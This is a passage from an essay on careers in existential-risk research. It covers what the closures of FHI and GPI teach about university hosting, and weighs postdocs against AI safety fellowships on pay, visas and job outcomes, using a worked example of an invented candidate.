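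A centre that fits into a university this way may have to give up some control over its research. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that he was too junior at Cambridge to have the freedom Bostrom had. CSER's board consisted mainly of professors who did not work on existential risk and whose views differed from his. In 2015 he considered resigning. He does not think CSER turned out badly, but it was quite different from the centre he would have built alone.

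One critic argued that CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had sacrificed their intellectual independence to satisfy their university, while FHI had kept its own. The critic gave few details, and Ó hÉigeartaigh rejected the charge. He thinks Bostrom was often right to resist pressure over research but should have given way on other matters. This is sensible advice for email accounts and travel forms, but it would not have settled the arguments over whom FHI could hire, because hiring decisions determined what research it could do.

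### Closing: the Global Priorities Institute

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a more conventional centre than FHI, which was unusually awkward for a university to host. GPI opened in January 2018 to study how people can do the most good, with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and another £2 million promised by two private donors, according to the online wiki entry *Global Priorities Institute*. Its staff published in leading philosophy and economics journals. Ough cited it as an organisation comparable to FHI that had survived the Faculty of Philosophy's bureaucracy.

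The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years, without giving a reason. It had a good record by ordinary academic standards. It had held 20 academic workshops, and its training programme for future economics doctoral students had sent 14 people to universities including Stanford, MIT and Chicago.

Open Philanthropy also supported GPI's running costs, giving £2.1 million through Effective Ventures Foundation and later another £2.4 million, partly through Oxford. GPI may have closed because this money ran out, because the university wanted the space for something else, or because the institute struggled to find a permanent leader. Its second director, Eva Vivalt, took leave from a post at the University of Toronto to run it, as she explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. No public evidence favours any of these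 explanations, and it would be wrong to count GPI as a second centre that Oxford forced to close. Still, its closure shows that academic respectability is not enough to keep a centre open.

Closing can be a reasonable choice. Sandberg is sad that FHI closed, but he warns that organisations can forget their purpose and keep using money that others could spend better. A centre that plans its own ending can let postdocs finish their contracts, help them find jobs and publish its unfinished questions for others. GPI left its research agendas and a list of its publications online. By contrast, one FHI researcher learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer.

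### Checks before choosing a host

A founder has the most influence over a university before signing an agreement with it, particularly if a donor has promised money that could go elsewhere. The founder should first find out who can block an appointment by asking for a list of every approval a donor-funded post requires. The founder should also ask when the department requested, advertised and filled its last five such posts. If these took nine months on average, a centre planning to hire eight people a year should expect to have about six appointments in progress at any time. The department may need another administrator to handle them, and the founder should ask the donor to pay for one.

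The centre can describe to the personnel office three people it might really want, such as a senior biologist, a former civil servant without a doctorate and a software engineer on a six-month contract, and ask for a written answer on whether the university could employ each of them, at what rank and on what pay. General assurances about interdisciplinary research are of little use by comparison. If the office would refuse two of the three, the centre should probably be based elsewhere.

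The founder should also find out which people in the university want the centre there and how long they are likely to stay. A sympathetic head of department may leave within three years, so any promise about hiring or independence needs to be in the agreement. Directors of other donor-funded centres will know how well the university keeps such promises, and a director who has left is worth talking to. The agreement should also name a deputy who can speak for the centre if the director is ill, suspended or busy. After that, someone from the centre should meet the department's head of administration every month.

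Finally, the founder needs agreed terms for leaving the university. The donor can write into the grant that unspent money will move with the team to a new host, or return to the donor if the university stops the centre from hiring for more than six months. The university can agree in advance who keeps the centre's name, data and website. FHI lost the ability to update its site in 2022, two years before it closed.

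A university still suits a centre that wants to teach, supervise doctorates and employ people who hope for academic careers. A team that mainly needs to hire engineers and former officials quickly will probably do better as an independent body.

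## Deciding whether to take a postdoc

A new PhD who wants to work on existential risk can take a postdoc at a specialised centre or in an ordinary department, a training fellowship, a fellowship at an AI company, or a permanent job outside academia. Postdocs usually last longer than fellowships and give researchers more freedom to choose their questions, but AI companies pay far more per month. Most of the evidence about later careers comes from AI safety, so it is of limited use to a volcanologist or a historian of nuclear weapons.

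### What each option offers

A postdoc at an existential risk centre normally pays the same as one in an ordinary department of the same university, because both follow the university's pay scale. The choice therefore depends more on research topic and colleagues. An epidemiologist in an epidemiology department works beside people who review for the main journals and sit on appointment panels, but may have to study a disease that could never threaten civilisation. At a centre, the same person can study the worst possible pandemics but may have no senior epidemiologist to read drafts.

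Some university fellowships have no link to existential risk but allow relevant work. The Harvard Gazette's *Announcing 2025 Kempner Institute Research Fellows* describes posts of up to three years at an institute that studies natural and artificial intelligence. Fellows set their own research agendas and receive a salary, research funding and mentoring. Someone who wants to understand how AI models work internally could probably do useful safety research there and remain a strong candidate for jobs in computer science.

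Training fellowships are much shorter. In autumn 2026, MATS paid fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks, or about $11,500 in total, and also covered living costs and travel. It helped foreign fellows get a J-1, the American visa for exchange visitors. MATS has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month for the 12-week programme that starts in January 2027. According to MATS, its summer programme runs from 1 June to 20 August and pays $19,200, and applications open on 17 December 2026. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley lasts five months, pays $8,400 a month and also offers visa support.

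MATS fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month. MATS wrote in its autumn announcement that over 80 per cent of fellows receive this extension, but in its next announcement that over 80 per cent of applicants do, which implies a lower chance for the average fellow. A separate estimate from 2026 is that about 75 per cent of all fellows continue.

AI companies also run safety fellowships. OpenAI (2026) is running a pilot from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 for outside researchers, who work with an OpenAI mentor and must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. They cannot use OpenAI's internal systems, so they miss one of the main advantages of working at a company. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $81,000 over 21 weeks. People with a J-1 or student visa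 that allowed them to work could apply, and OpenAI considered other visas case by case.

Anthropic's safety programme lasts four months. Mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. Anthropic reports that more than 65 per cent of its fellows have published work from the programme, including the *TASTE* study of research judgement. It also says that over 35 per cent of fellows in past cohorts later joined the company full-time. An earlier advertisement offered $3,850 a week in the United States or £2,310 in Britain. At that rate, a fellow in London would earn about £40,000 in four months, roughly a new Cambridge research associate's annual salary. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for fellows, so they need an existing right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

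Anthropic's two newest fellowships pay even more, but they are not for existential risk research as such. From 12 January to 8 May 2027, STEM Fellows and Conceptual Reasoning Fellows will test Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on hard problems in their own disciplines and help to improve its reasoning. Some of the suggested projects for lawyers and policy researchers do concern AI policy. The pay is $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. Even the bottom of that range is over 50% more per week than the roughly $3,800 Anthropic offered STEM Fellows in a summer 2026 pilot.

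Most people who have just finished a doctorate would not qualify for Anthropic's STEM fellowship, because applicants need several years' experience, such as a postdoc. Anthropic's other fellowship accepts people still completing a doctorate in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*. Anthropic will not sponsor visas for either fellowship, and applications closed on 28 October.

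A philosopher who worries about extinction also has to decide whether this work would reduce the risk. Training an AI system to reason better about ethics and policy might make it safer, but it could also make the system more capable generally. Anthropic already uses the pilot's tests and datasets in training Claude.

The terms of permanent jobs vary too much to summarise, but there are good figures on AI researchers who leave American universities. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to government employment records for 42,000 people. Those who moved permanently to industry earned 63 per cent more afterwards than similar people who changed jobs within academia. They also published 65 per cent fewer papers a year. Few of them work on safety, and some may have left because they were tired of writing papers. A think tank would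 probably pay less than a technology company but might want its staff to publish as much as possible.

| Option | Length | Pay before tax | Who chooses the question | Publication | Visa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSER environmental postdoc | About 22 months | £37,694 to £46,049 a year | Mainly the postdoc | Expected | University can normally sponsor |
| Kempner fellowship at Harvard | Up to three years | Salary and research money | The fellow | Expected | University can normally sponsor |
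| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks, with a possible 6 to 12 more months | $5,000 a month, then $7,680 | Fellow and mentor | Common | J-1 support |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 21 weeks | $3,850 a week | Fellow and mentor, within OpenAI's priorities | Paper, dataset or similar expected | Some existing visas accepted |
| Anthropic safety fellowship | Four months | $3,850 a week in an earlier round | Fellow, from mentors' proposals | Paper or similar expected | No sponsorship |
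| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | Four months | $100,000 to $167,000 in total | Fellow and Anthropic, on Claude's reasoning | Candidate should ask | No sponsorship |
| Permanent job in industry | Open-ended | 63% more than in academia, on average | Mainly the employer | Often restricted | Depends on the employer |

### Weighing pay against freedom to publish

At the top of its range, the Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship pays about as much in four months as a Cambridge research associate on £42,000 a year earns in three years. Even at the bottom of the range, a fellow could then go 18 months without income and still match the associate's earnings over the full 22 months. San Francisco is expensive and these figures are before tax, but a fellow could still save enough to pay for an independent project or a long search for the right postdoc.

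Four months away from academic research is unlikely to harm anyone's chances of a university job, but several years without publications might, because hiring panels use publications to judge people they have never worked with. Researchers in industry accept lower pay to avoid such a gap. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, cite evidence that research jobs that allow publication pay roughly 20 per cent less than similar jobs that forbid it. If the job that forbids it pays $200,000, the difference would be about $40,000 a year.

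Freedom to publish matters more than usual in this field, because a safety researcher may find something that embarrasses the employer. Before joining a company, a candidate should ask who approves papers, how long approval takes and whether the company has ever stopped a paper. A university centre may also restrict publication, reasonably holding back details that would help someone make a weapon. Holders of the Buterin fellowship must give away half their pay if they join certain AI companies within two years.

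### Where CSER and FHI postdocs went

In 2015, Huw Price predicted that most CSER postdocs would go on to careers in their home disciplines. That prediction can now be compared with what some of them did. He also hoped they would keep their links with existential risk research, and expected some more specialised jobs to appear as the field grew.

Two of the first three hires fit the prediction. Bonnie Wintle returned to Australia and continued to study expert judgement at the University of Melbourne. Yang Liu worked on decision theory in Cambridge's philosophy faculty. Shahar Avin stayed at CSER, became a senior research associate and focused on the risks of AI.

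Two of the next three known appointees also went back to an established discipline. Adrian Currie became a philosopher at the University of Exeter and Julius Weitzdörfer returned to law at the University of Hagen in Germany, while Simon Beard stayed at CSER. That makes four of the six, so Price was right about this small group. But if the six were a random sample of all CSER postdocs, the share of all postdocs who went back could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 96 per cent.

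Later staff had more specialised jobs to choose from. Jess Whittlestone went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Matthijs Maas moved to a nonprofit that studies law and AI. Asaf Tzachor, who worked on food security, took an academic post at Reichman University in Israel. Specialists in AI policy could work at think tanks that barely existed in 2015, but food security researchers still depended mainly on universities.

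The best-known people from FHI were more likely to leave academia. Jan Leike worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI before joining Anthropic. Miles Brundage went to OpenAI, Stuart Armstrong co-founded the company Aligned AI, and Owain Evans founded a research nonprofit. Anders Sandberg joined the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, and Toby Ord stayed at Oxford. The four who left universities all worked on AI, so their subject probably affected their choices more than anything FHI did.

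These names give too favourable a picture, because people who became prominent are easy to trace, while someone who took an unrelated job after a two-year contract may appear only on an old staff page. Whether someone has returned to their home discipline is also partly a matter of judgement, especially for a researcher like Wintle, who already worked across several. CSER could settle the question by publishing what every former postdoc was doing two and five years after leaving, without names if necessary. Meanwhile, a candidate can ask for the same information about the last five people to hold similar posts.

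### What happens after a training fellowship

The largest collection of outcomes is the set of profiles mentioned earlier, which one researcher compiled by hand from the LinkedIn pages of 647 current and former fellows. Of these fellows, 21.5 per cent had done at least one other fellowship. The share who did another fellowship later was 11.1 per cent, but it varied a lot by programme, with 20.2 per cent for ERA, a research fellowship based in Cambridge, and 6.9 per cent for MATS.

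Roughly 80 per cent of the fellowship alumni with profiles seemed to still be working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The researcher produced this figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and warned that it was only a rough indication. The profiles probably cover between a third and a half of all alumni, because many people do not list their fellowship, and those who left the field have the least reason to list it. If the profiles cover 40 per cent of alumni and only half of the others stayed in AI safety, the share of all alumni still in the field would be 62 per cent.

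MATS's own figures are similar. In spring 2026 it reported that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, and it later gave 75 per cent for those who finished before 2026. The second group includes another year of graduates, some of whom may have been completing degrees or looking for work, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean older alumni are leaving the field.

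MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 answers, of which the published table covers 106. Across all cohorts in the table, about 64 per cent of respondents had published something since the programme and 46 per cent had received further funding. Publication takes time, and only 36 per cent of respondents from the two latest cohorts had published, compared with 77 per cent from earlier ones.

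The survey's employment figures are less useful. In the table, 95 per cent of respondents work at AI safety organisations and 81 per cent at leading AI companies. These categories may overlap, but MATS's written summary gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50 to 80 per cent or more, depending on the cohort. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the figures are not a reliable guide to a candidate's chance of getting a job.

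Respondents also reported how MATS had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skills were the most common single answer, so MATS's conclusion that connections and credentials mattered more is true only if one adds the last three answers together. Someone who already has good papers and a well-known referee may therefore gain less from a fellowship than someone arriving from another field.

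### Whether fellowships repeat the insecurity of postdocs

In 2026 a commentator on an effective altruism forum argued that AI safety had recreated the insecurity of postdoc life on a shorter cycle. People go from a ten-week programme to an extension, then to a grant, another fellowship or a job search, and must compete again each time. If so, the high share of alumni who stay in the field could include people moving between temporary posts.

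The timetable supports this. A person who does MATS, receives a 12-month extension and then finds a job has to win three competitions within about 15 months. A postdoc with a three-year contract has to win only one, and can usually work for about two years before preparing for the next. But a postdoc on a 12-month contract, like the one CSER advertised in 2025, is hardly better off than the MATS fellow.

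Older data from MATS also fits the argument. A co-director reported that 63 per cent of past participants had applied for money to work independently straight after the programme. MATS followed one group of 18 people for five months after their extensions. Six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. Eighteen people are too few to give a reliable unemployment rate, and employers have created many jobs since then.

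The 647 profiles give less support to the idea that people do one fellowship after another. Almost 89 per cent list no later fellowship, partly because some people had only just finished or were still taking part, and a MATS extension counts as part of the original fellowship. Even so, if repeated fellowships were the normal route, a much larger share should have done a second. Some of the repetition may also be harmless, and one commenter compared it to students trying several internships before they graduate.

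The commentator is probably right that the cycles are short, but has not shown that most people stay trapped in them. Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety workers that separates permanent jobs from fixed-term contracts, grants and fellowships. Fellowship organisers could collect this data by asking alumni, two years after they leave, what kind of contract they have and when it ends.

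Longer programmes may help. In August 2026 MATS announced a Residency of 6 to 24 months for people with a substantial research record. One of its three tracks is open to recent PhDs who want an alternative to a conventional postdoc, and another is a two-year staff researcher post. Residents also get four to eight weeks of support at the end while they arrange their next job. A two-year place would be about as secure as many postdocs, but MATS will accept at most 30 people a year, while other programmes train 2,000 or more. Applications next open in March 2027.

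The history of American postdocs suggests that more money does not necessarily make research careers more secure. Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025) report in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* that the number of postdocs roughly quadrupled between 1979 and 2019, growing much faster than the number of faculty. When the budget of the National Institutes of Health doubled in the early 2000s, demand for postdocs and their supply both grew, and their working conditions got worse. AI safety donors could repeat this mistake if they keep funding more trainees without also funding longer-term jobs.

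Insecurity may also harm people's wellbeing. In a survey of people in AI safety, 60 per cent reported feeling like impostors, 29 per cent reported hopelessness or depression, and 45 per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. Thinking about human extinction every day must be hard on some people, but distress is also common among early-career researchers in general. When *Nature* surveyed about 7,600 postdocs, 51 per cent had considered leaving because of mental health concerns related to their work. An analysis of nine studies found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24 per cent of doctoral students.

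These surveys used different questions and covered different groups, so they can't show who is worse off. But they make it plausible that long hours, competition and uncertain careers cause much of the distress in AI safety, as the same commentator argued. Employers can help by offering longer contracts, giving early warning about renewals and discouraging weekend work. Candidates can learn a lot by privately asking current postdocs how often they work in the evening.

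### Pressures from outside the field

University centres compete with the technology industry for AI researchers. By 2019, 68 per cent of the American AI researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues tracked worked in industry, up from 48 per cent in 2001. The gap in top pay has widened even more. In 2021, the best-paid 1 per cent in industry earned $1.94 million, compared with $392,000 for their counterparts in universities, both in 2015 dollars.

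Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions are the most likely to leave academia for industry. Their work tended to become less novel and less influential after the move. Schneier and Sanders, citing this research, report that the most cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two very different groups, so it does not mean that an ordinary new PhD is 100 times more likely to leave. But the highly cited early-career researchers are the people an existential risk centre would want as its next supervisors.

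In biology, the Trump administration's freezing and cancelling of research grants could affect recruitment for work on pandemics. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed doctoral students and postdocs in American biomedical laboratories in March 2025, asking about their plans and what they would have answered six months earlier, before the freezes and cancellations began. The share who expected to stay in academia fell from 66 to 44 per cent, and the share who expected to stay in the United States fell from 93 to 72 per cent.

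According to Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.*, 916 of the more than 13,000 people contacted responded to the survey, or about 7 per cent. The most worried people may have been the most likely to reply. Respondents could also have misremembered how they felt before, but about a quarter of them had already answered the question on satisfaction with the PhD in 2024, and their memories of it proved accurate. Sadun acknowledges that people do not always act on their stated plans.

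Agarwal notes in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future* that foreign researchers' plans to stay in the United States fell more than those of Americans. Existential risk centres in Britain and elsewhere in Europe may therefore receive more applications from good biologists for a few years, which helps the centres but means candidates face more competition. The effect could later reverse, because doctoral admissions at major American research universities have fallen by 15 per cent, so fewer people will finish doctorates there in the early 2030s.

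### Questions to ask before accepting

Suppose Leena, an Indian citizen, is finishing a doctorate in epidemiology at Edinburgh in May 2027. She hopes to become a lecturer and wants to work on engineered pandemics. A British existential risk centre offers her a two-year postdoc at £40,000 a year. A training fellowship in Berkeley offers her a 12-week place starting on 1 June, on the same terms as MATS's summer programme. Both offers and the answers below are invented.

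| Question | Postdoc | Training fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| How many months of pay are certain? | 24 | Less than 3 |
| What might follow? | An extension, if a donor renews the grant | A further 6 to 12 months, for about three in four fellows |
| Who will read her drafts? | The director, a political scientist, and an outside epidemiologist who has offered monthly meetings | A biosecurity researcher, every week |
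| Who chooses the question? | Leena, within engineered pandemics | Leena and her mentor |
| Can she publish? | Yes, after a check for dangerous details | Yes, after the same check |
| Who arranges the visa? | The university, for the whole contract | The organiser, for 12 weeks at first |
| When must she apply for her next job? | After about a year | Immediately |
| What did the last five people do next? | Two lectureships, two policy jobs, one unknown | Three nonprofit jobs, one doctorate, one job search |

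The postdoc guarantees her £80,000, or about $104,000, over two years, and the fellowship guarantees $19,200. If she has a 75 per cent chance of an extension and extensions last nine months on average, she can expect about nine and a half months of work and $71,000 in total from the fellowship. The fellowship pays more per month, but she would have to find other work for the rest of the two years.

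Her visa makes a gap more serious. A British colleague who failed to get an extension could go home and apply for jobs, but Leena might have to leave the United States without any right to return to Britain. Some J-1 visa holders must also spend two years in their home country before they can get certain other American visas, so she should ask whether that rule applies to her.

She should probably take the postdoc. Two years is long enough to write the papers an epidemiology department will look for, and two recent postdocs at the centre became lecturers. Supervision is the weak point. Before signing, she should speak to the outside epidemiologist, ask how many of last year's scheduled meetings with other postdocs took place, and find out whether the centre pays for the adviser's time. She should also assume the contract will end after two years, since even FHI extended only about 30 per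 cent of its appointments, by Sandberg's rough estimate.

The fellowship would suit her better if she were unsure whether she liked the subject, had a job to return to, or could not get the epidemiologist to commit to regular meetings. She may also be able to do both, since the fellowship ends on 20 August and she could ask the centre to let her start the postdoc in September. If the grant has a fixed end date, this could shorten the postdoc by up to three months, but she would arrive with a mentor who knows the subject and already has a project under way.
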